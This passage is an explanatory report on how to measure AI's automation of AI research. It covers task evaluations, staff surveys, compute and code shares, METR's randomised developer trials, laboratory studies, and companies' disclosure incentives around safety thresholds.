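*Task evaluations* give an AI system a piece of research work and score the result. In one system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic listed tasks such as training a language model, forecasting a time series and training a controller for a four-legged robot. OpenAI's PaperBench asks AI agents to replicate published papers. Such tests measure what AI can do, which may differ greatly from what a company uses it for. Real projects have vaguer goals, last longer and involve other people, so high scores can overstate how close automation is. But once a model solves nearly every task, the test can't measure further improvement. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the system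 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that by April 2026 the model had beaten the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks.

*Staff surveys* can ask how many hours AI saves, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. People may overestimate the benefit while a tool is new, then take it for granted. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers may stop thinking of a fully automated task as part of their job, so their answers would leave out the tasks that AI has taken over most completely.

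*Time allocation* can be measured without relying on researchers' memories. Software, possibly using AI, would classify what researchers do on their screens, such as writing code, designing experiments or checking AI's work. A large shift from doing research tasks to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and a change in company priorities could also shift how people spend their time. As with any measure based on shares of time, tracking has to start before AI takes over the tasks.

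*Headcount* could fall if fewer researchers can do the same work. But it could also rise, because people become more valuable when AI speeds up everything except the few tasks it cannot do. Funding and company strategy affect hiring too.

An AI company's *use of computing* can be divided into training models, running experiments, serving customers and running models for its own staff. If staff use grows faster than customer use, the company is probably handing more work to AI. Comparing the two helps to remove the effect of general growth. A more efficient model can hide the change because it does the same work with less computing.

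*Capital share* is the percentage of all R&D spending that goes to computing. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, for reasons shown in the worked example below.

*Permission lists* record which actions AI may take without a person's approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. They describe how much freedom AI has, not how much work it does, and they can understate that freedom if staff approve every request without reading it.

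| Measure | Ease of collection, according to Chan and colleagues | Commercial sensitivity | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task evaluations | High | Low | Run the tests themselves |
| Staff surveys | High | Low | Design the questions and run the survey under contract |
| Time allocation | Moderate | Low to moderate | Build the tracking software |
| Headcount | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Estimate it from public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn |
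| Use of computing | Moderate to high | High | Make rough estimates from spending |
| Capital share | High | Moderate | Collect it confidentially, if they are a government |
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Audit them with the company's cooperation |

Companies can most comfortably publish task evaluations and staff surveys. But the evaluations measure AI's ability rather than its use, and the surveys depend on people's impressions.

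### What the CSET workshop adds

Toner and colleagues propose indicators that measure the research work itself. One is the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, including how often a person has to step in and what fraction of improvements would earn AI first authorship. They mark this indicator as especially valuable, but not as especially easy to collect. Another is whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, people could remain central to AI research even while AI takes over most of today's tasks.

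They also sort tests of AI research ability into levels, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting the direction of a whole research programme. In January 2026 they knew of no tests for the top two levels. Tests of how long a task AI can complete are more developed. They measure a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. Citing METR, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a model from March 2024 could complete tasks of about four minutes half the time, and that a model from two years later could do the same for tasks of 12 hours.

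A third indicator is the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. A company that gains a lot from automated research may prefer to keep its strongest model to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had a stronger internal model and did not plan to release it. But companies can also hold models back because of cost or safety, so the gap is weak evidence of automation on its own.

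Better data might not settle the main disagreement at the workshop, which was whether AI research would accelerate rapidly or slow down once only the hard tasks were left. If AI cannot operate a mouse reliably, those who expected a slowdown can call that a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected acceleration can blame poor software. If AI automates a growing share of tasks, those who expected acceleration can predict that the gains will compound, while the others can reply that companies are automating the easy tasks first. Rapid automation is compatible with both views until progress speeds up or stalls.

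### Why the capital share can fall as AI does more

Chan and colleagues expect the capital share to rise as AI takes over human work. They warn that larger training runs, changes in computing prices and waste can also move it. In a standard economic model, the price of AI can even move the share in the opposite direction from automation.

Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks. AI does a fraction *b* of them at a price *p* per unit of work, and people do the rest at a wage *w* per unit. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how readily a company does more of one task and less of another when their prices change. A company that minimises its costs buys an amount of each task proportional to its price raised to the power −σ. Spending is price times amount, so it is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − σ. Adding up the spending over all tasks gives:

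capital share = b·p^(1−σ) / (b·p^(1−σ) + (1 − b)·w^(1−σ))

As an illustration, suppose σ is 0.5, which means that the tasks cannot easily replace one another, and *w* is 1. If AI does half of the tasks and costs as much as people, the capital share is 50%. If the price of AI then falls to 0.25, the company uses twice as much AI work relative to human work, since 0.25^(−0.5) is 2. At a quarter of the price, twice as much AI work costs half as much, so for every $50 the company spends on people, its spending on AI falls from $50 to $25, and the capital share drops to 33%.

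| Fraction of tasks done by AI (*b*) | Price of AI (*p*) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.0625 | 50% |

Extending AI to 80% of the tasks raises the share to 67%, but a further fall in price brings it back to 50%. An analyst who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that nothing had changed, although AI had gone from doing half of the tasks to 80%.

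Whether a fall in price raises or lowers the capital share depends on σ. If tasks could easily replace one another, with σ at 2, the fall in price from 1 to 0.25 would raise the share from 50% to 80%. Todd suggested in May 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that computing prices might be rising. In the second row of the table, doubling the price to 0.5 would raise the share from 33% to 41% without any extra automation.

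The model also leaves out most of what AI companies spend on computing, because it includes only computing that does research tasks. A company that spent $100 million on researchers, $300 million on training and experiments, and $20 million on running AI agents for its staff would have a capital share of 76%. Doubling the spending on agents would raise this to 77%, while doubling the spending on training and experiments would raise it to 86%. An analyst would also need a breakdown of computing use to see automation in such figures.

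### How much of the code does AI write?

The best-known published figures are for the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement to investors that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, a figure that covers many programmers who do no AI research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

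The 80% is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this conservative, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines come from automatic tools. The growth in engineers' output supports that view. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so the 20% not traced to Claude was 1.6 times as much as the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Since engineers now direct and review code more than they type it, much of that 20% probably came from Claude or other software.

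The same numbers show why a share of code cannot measure how much human work AI has replaced. If engineers still wrote 1 unit by hand and Claude added 7 more, Claude's share would be 87.5%, even though it had replaced none of their work. Some of the added code may also have limited value. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its earlier level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have been done, so it did not save the company four years of salary.

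Writing code is also only part of doing research. Suppose a researcher used to spend 30% of the working week writing code, and the rest choosing questions, planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI took over 80% of the coding, it would be doing 24% of the researcher's old work. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the researcher would do the same work only 1.4 times as fast, by the formula in the first section.

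Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies a large gain in research. If each line is as useful and concise as before, a researcher's effective output more than doubles in all the models he considers. He reasons that people would not keep producing so much code unless it was useful to them. In the earlier example of an engineer whose output is worth the square root of documents times code, eight times as much code multiplies the value by √8, or about 2.8. If the new code is twice as wordy as the old, the true increase in code is fourfold and the value only doubles.

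Wordiness is therefore a serious problem for this argument. Anthropic itself says that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Coding agents probably save these researchers a lot of time, but the code figures can't show that research output has doubled.

### What staff report

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff several times. In a survey it published in December 2025, 132 engineers and researchers said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. The 60% figure is closer to a measure of adoption than of task share, because it includes work where Claude only helped.

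A month before, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had reported a much larger gain. The evaluator Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan, said the median estimate was a twofold gain and the mean was over threefold. These estimates came from "power users", so they are a poor guide to the average employee. Wijk suspected they were too high even for this group.

In March 2026, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they could produce with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was better than most because it covered projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes tasks people take on only because AI has made them easy. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate such gains, as METR's research has shown.

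METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about automation. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. If the question is whether AI can replace a researcher, this makes automation look less advanced. Staff surveys can therefore understate automation as well as overstate it, even within one company.

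### Tests that look more like research

*When AI builds itself* describes several tests that go beyond writing code. In one, Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so it does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. The test supplies the goal and the measure of success, which researchers usually have to work out for themselves.

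Another, more open-ended test concerned whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor had scored 60 points and the strong model trained on correct answers 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

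The agents designed every experiment in this project, which is evidence that AI can do more than follow instructions. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. One successful project is also weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on problems that nobody had selected for them.

Anthropic tried to test judgement more directly on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier.

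The 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had done badly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, models won about 20% of the time. A model with those scores would win about 42% of the time across both sets combined. The win rate in everyday research depends on how often researchers take wrong turns, which this test does not measure. The improvement between models is more informative, provided the Claude judge does not increasingly prefer answers from newer Claude models.

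### From productive staff to faster progress

The companies' safety policies depend on a broader quantity, the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues describe Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind has a threshold for machine-learning R&D in its framework and recommends strong security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development.

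Making staff four times as productive may not double the pace of progress, because researchers may run out of computing power for experiments and extra ideas may be worth less than the first ones. For example, if the pace of progress were proportional to research labour to the power 0.4, a fourfold increase in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.4, or about 1.7. With a power of 0.5, the factor would be 2. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could therefore depend on this exponent, which nobody knows precisely.

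In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but was less confident in that rating because its best task evaluations had saturated. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of AI research was "in line with current trends".

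By November the margin had become very small. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still maintained that using the model did not double its overall pace. Mowshowitz objects that the uncertainty is too large to support this claim. He quotes an estimate of 1.88 for the pace of progress, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave a factor of at least 2.

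His objection is convincing as a point about confidence. An estimate of 1.88 makes it more likely than not that the factor is below 2, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. METR's figure was also for a later internal model, so it does not directly measure what Mythos 5.2 does.

### What companies have to disclose

One day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it *had* met its threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The two statements are compatible, because the threshold applies when the company either observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on future models. Still, someone who read only the system card could come away with a quite different impression from someone who read only the S-1.

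A company preparing to list its shares must tell investors about material risks, which can include automated research. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing used to train certain models. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice did little to reveal indicators of automated AI research. For example, neither requires companies to publish the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic and Google released their figures voluntarily.

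Companies have reasons to choose high figures. Reporting large gains from Claude helps Anthropic sell it, and Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic published its figures on code while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick sees "some marketing" in the figures, along with sincere beliefs.

Companies also have reasons to choose low figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company that crosses its own safety threshold may also have to do more to protect its models and justify their release. Anthropic therefore had an incentive to report both a large increase in code and a less than twofold increase in progress. Both figures could still be accurate, but they are worth checking separately because they may be biased in different directions.

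The checks so far have been uneven. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust entitled to request an external review of the August risk report did not request one. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its conflict of interest. Such a review may catch omissions, but it cannot replace an independent one.

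Toner and colleagues warn that stricter disclosure rules might lead companies' lawyers to restrict information that staff now share informally with officials. They suggest giving governments the sensitive details and the public a more general account. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that companies report computing use and capital share confidentially, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the most important case, in which one company automates its research much faster than the others.

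## Do researchers' own estimates match timed work?

Many claims about how much faster AI makes research, including those from AI companies' staff, are people's own estimates. To make one, a person has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A postdoc who finishes a data analysis in two hours with a coding agent, and thinks it would otherwise have taken six, will report a threefold speed-up. If it would have taken three hours, the actual speed-up was 1.5-fold. The postdoc will probably never find out, because few people repeat a finished analysis by hand, and a second attempt would go faster anyway.

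A survey's answer options can make researchers' estimates less accurate. In the survey for *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 climate scientists estimated how many hours their work would have taken without an AI assistant. They also chose a speed-up from a list that had no option between "no speedup" and "2x–3x faster", so someone who had worked 1.5 times as fast could not answer accurately.

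A randomised trial uses measured times instead of researchers' guesses about how long their tasks would have taken without AI. It randomly assigns each task to be done with or without AI, so with enough tasks the two groups should be about equally hard. The average time for the tasks done without AI is then a rough estimate of how long the others would have taken without it. The comparison can't show how AI changed the time for any single task, since nobody does the same task both ways.

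### Sixteen developers in early 2025

The best-known trial of this kind is reported in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each.

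The developers first listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They logged their own hours and usually recorded their screens, which let METR check the logs.

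| Source | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Result of the trial | 119 minutes |

AI made the tasks take 19% longer, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. This difference of 39 percentage points is often quoted as "about 40 points".

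The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the effect of AI. The recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the time seem shorter.

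### Was the slowdown real?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including most of the obvious ones. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

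Developers rarely broke the rules on AI use. METR found three cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. In the recorded tasks that allowed AI, developers used it about 84% of the time.

Developers may have taken longer with AI partly because they did more work. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time when they could use it. However, the slowdown was smaller among developers who said their tasks had grown, and METR saw little difference in quality. METR left this explanation open.

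METR agrees that the setting was unusual. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. METR expected that AI could speed up people who were starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

These checks split an already small group into smaller ones, so none is strong evidence on its own. The group's size also affects the main result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and found that the slowdown depends on the kind of average. If two tasks each take 100 minutes without AI, and with AI one takes 50 minutes and the other 200, the total time rises by 25%. But in an average where halving and doubling cancel out, the typical task is no slower. METR's 19% slowdown is this second kind of average. Measured by total hours, the slowdown was 24%.

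METR estimated that tasks took between 2% and 39% longer with AI (95% interval). Lijo's method, which allows more for the small number of developers, gives an interval from 0.2% shorter to 42% longer. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped with anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

The evidence that the developers overestimated how much AI sped them up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. Even if AI had made no difference to their times, their estimate would have been 20 percentage points too high.

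### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as more developers were switching to coding agents. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
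|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR still thinks that AI probably sped up these developers and that the trial understates the gain, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to decline to join the trial, so if their expectations are partly right, the trial is missing some of the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse because lower pay gives people less reason to put up with slower work.

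Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours each, which AI shortens by 5%. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial records a saving of 5%, but across all ten tasks AI would cut the work by about half, from 38 hours to about 19.

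METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. But as the example shows, a few missing tasks can hide most of the gain if AI helps greatly with them. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the effect of the missing data. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample, 12% for tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD estimated a true speed-up of roughly 20% by assuming that half of the data was missing and resembled the best results in the sample. This estimate is useful, but it can't account for missing tasks with larger gains than any in the sample.

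Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, the completed ones would make work without AI look faster than it is, which would again understate the gain from AI.

Timing is harder when a developer runs several agents at once. Suppose two agents work at the same time for an hour, on tasks that would each take an hour by hand. A developer who logs an hour for each task will appear to have saved nothing, despite finishing two hours of work in one. A developer who logs only the minutes spent typing could overstate the savings by leaving out the time lost in switching between tasks. METR's first trial assigned tasks one at a time, so it may have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

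Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, so the time they saved may overstate how much more useful work they did. Some said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, which could bias the estimate in either direction. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up grew between early 2025 and early 2026.

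One solution is to compare two AI models instead of asking people to work without AI. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), all participants had the same task of making a program for training an AI model run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design gives participants less reason to drop out, but it measures only the difference between the two models. Calculating the full gain from Fable 5 would still require measuring how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI.

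### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more *value* they produced with AI. In one version, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

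METR expects speed gains to exceed value gains because of the "Cadillac tasks" from the first section, which people would skip without AI. Suppose the postdoc in the cancer laboratory spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on the usual work, and 4 hours getting an agent to build a website for the laboratory's data. Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, and the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours. The postdoc can therefore truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is only as useful as 6 hours of the usual work, the value of the week has risen by 5%, from 40 hours of the usual work to 42.

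Value measures progress better, but it is harder to judge. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The survey also asked people to look back, and they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. This is close to the estimate from developers in the first trial, who believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. But those developers actually took longer with AI, so the agreement between the two estimates doesn't show that the survey's is accurate. It may still be right for the people surveyed, who were a more varied group doing a wider range of work.

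METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suggests that its staff may have known about the earlier gap and corrected for it, or corrected too much. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first of these four explanations, but only timed work could show which is right. The survey also doesn't represent technical workers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

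Language models can also estimate how much time AI saves, but their estimates are still guesses. In January 2026 METR collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR also asked several of the staff members for their own estimates, which were all lower than the model's.

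### From software to the laboratory

The closest laboratory equivalent to METR's trials involved beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of molecular biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Only 4 people with AI and 5 without it completed the core sequence of tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier, which is stronger evidence of a speed-up.

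Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' study, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that the models would have helped. METR's developers hardly changed their minds. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%. The difference may be that a failed cell culture is easier to notice than an extra half-hour spent at a computer.

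For desk work outside software, the timed gains are clearer but modest. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators extracted data from the plans for medical trials. Their median time was 150 minutes when they started from an empty spreadsheet and 90 minutes when AI had already filled it in, a 40% reduction. The mean fell by 28%. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested a design tool on 100 designers and product managers, and those with access finished about 20% sooner. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool. The 20% also covers only people who completed the tasks, so the comparison could be misleading if the tool affected who finished.

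Timing a task can also miss extra work that AI causes later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents made people more productive at building websites but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, which could slow down later changes. Lijo describes an experiment on management consultants that included a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those with AI and some training took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% reached the right answer. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. At that rate, AI saves time overall only if fixing a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245).

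Results from software should carry over best to work that is also digital and quick to check, such as data analysis and simulation. In the imagined cancer laboratory, data analysis takes up only 10 of the 100 days. Scientists' own estimates also suggest that AI helps more with code than with other work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists who had joined a free ChatGPT plan. According to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), 251 scientists surveyed for the study estimated that without AI, coding would take about three times as long and coming up with ideas about twice as long.

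Checking also takes longer when it requires an experiment. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. About 44% of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. Both surveys probably attracted keen users of AI, and neither timed anyone. None of the trials described here timed experienced bench scientists on their own projects, so how much AI affects that work is largely unknown.

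### How much to discount a self-report

The 40-point gap from 2025 can be used to correct other self-reports in at least two ways, which give very different answers. The developers in 2025 took 119 minutes when they thought they had taken 80, which is 39 minutes longer, or 1.49 times as long. If a person reports working three times as fast, a 100-minute task took them 33 minutes by their own estimate. Adding 39 minutes makes 72 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4. Multiplying the 33 minutes by 1.49 instead gives about 50 minutes, a speed-up of 2.

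| Reported speed-up | After adding 39 minutes per 100 | After multiplying the time by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

The two methods agree only for the developers they came from. The first method would give even someone who finished every task instantly a corrected speed-up of just 2.6, which is absurd. People do give answers like the one in the last row. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff gave answers as high as 12 in informal polls in October 2026, though METR called the polls very weak evidence.

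The size of the gap is also uncertain. The only study METR knows of that compared self-reports with timed work for the same people and the same measure is its own trial of 16 developers. Given the trial's interval for the slowdown, the gap could be anywhere from 22 to 59 percentage points. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that benefits were more common in people's perceptions than in objective measurements. This supports the direction of the error, but not any particular size.

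The errors have probably also changed since 2025. In the first trial, people did not seem to change their tasks because of AI, so the website effect had little influence on their estimates. In 2026 it may account for much of a reported gain. People now do other things while agents work, which makes it harder to remember how much time they spent on a task. Some respondents have also heard about the 2025 result and may adjust their answers.

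A reported gain of 20% or 30% is therefore very weak evidence of any gain. A reported threefold gain probably indicates some gain, especially since the late-2025 trial also suggests one, but it should count as an upper limit unless the question excluded tasks that people would have skipped without AI.

The estimate may also cover only part of the job. The researcher in the previous section spent 30% of the week coding. If they report a threefold gain in coding and are right, the whole job is 1.25 times as fast. If the true gain in coding is 1.5 times, the whole job is 1.11 times as fast. Applying the threefold gain to the whole job would be a much larger error than believing the researcher's estimate for coding.

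## Do AI use and faster tasks lead to more and better research output?

A scientist who finishes tasks faster may not produce more or better results. If an indicator of AI use tracks a real change in research, scientists, developers or firms with higher scores should later differ from those with lower scores in how they work or what they produce, and other factors should not explain the difference.

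Economists usually test this by comparing how output changes after adopting AI with how it changes among non-adopters over the same period. Suppose the cancer laboratory published four papers a year before it used AI and six afterwards, while a similar laboratory without AI went from four to five. The second laboratory's increase suggests that the first would have published one of its two extra papers without AI, so economists would attribute only the other to AI.

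This comparison works only if both laboratories would have grown equally without AI. The adopter may already have been growing faster because it had an ambitious new director, which is a selection problem. Or it may have won a large grant and bought AI tools to handle the extra data, in which case growth led to adoption. Similar trends before adoption make selection less likely, but they can't rule out a grant that arrived in the same month as the AI tools. Random assignment deals with both problems, but it can be hard to carry out, as METR found when developers declined to work without AI.

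### From lines of code to released software

Software is well suited to measuring effects on output because developers leave dated records of each stage of their work. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a developer saves related changes as a "commit", then proposes them in a "pull request", which other people review. Each project has its own "repository", and developers publish finished versions to users as "releases". *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers through these stages.

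The researchers identified adopters from usage records for GitHub's own AI tools and from traces that other tools leave in public code, such as a configuration file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. Going back a year made it less likely that the comparison developers were privately using the same tool. Requiring activity on that date reduced the risk of mistaking a busy spell for an effect of AI.

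| Change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents that a developer supervises (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work without supervision added commits equal to another 34% of the developers' earlier output. Summing the effects of all three kinds of tool gives about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

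The gain in commits holds up under several checks. Commits had followed similar trends among adopters and their matches before adoption. Demirer and colleagues also applied the method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, raised commits by 23%. Even if that 23% came entirely from a general burst of activity around new tools, such a burst would explain only about a fifth of the 109% gain. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. These users had adopted the tool months earlier, so their reasons for adopting it would hardly explain the timing.

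The drop in gains from commits to releases is less certain because the two figures describe different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had released something before adoption, and most had not. Those who had may be more active than average. Supervised agents raised commits by 62% in the most active quarter of the sample, compared with 109% in the full sample. If developers who publish releases resemble that quarter, the gain falls from 62% for commits to 20% for releases, which is still a large drop but smaller than one from 109% to 20%.

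### How human work limits the gain

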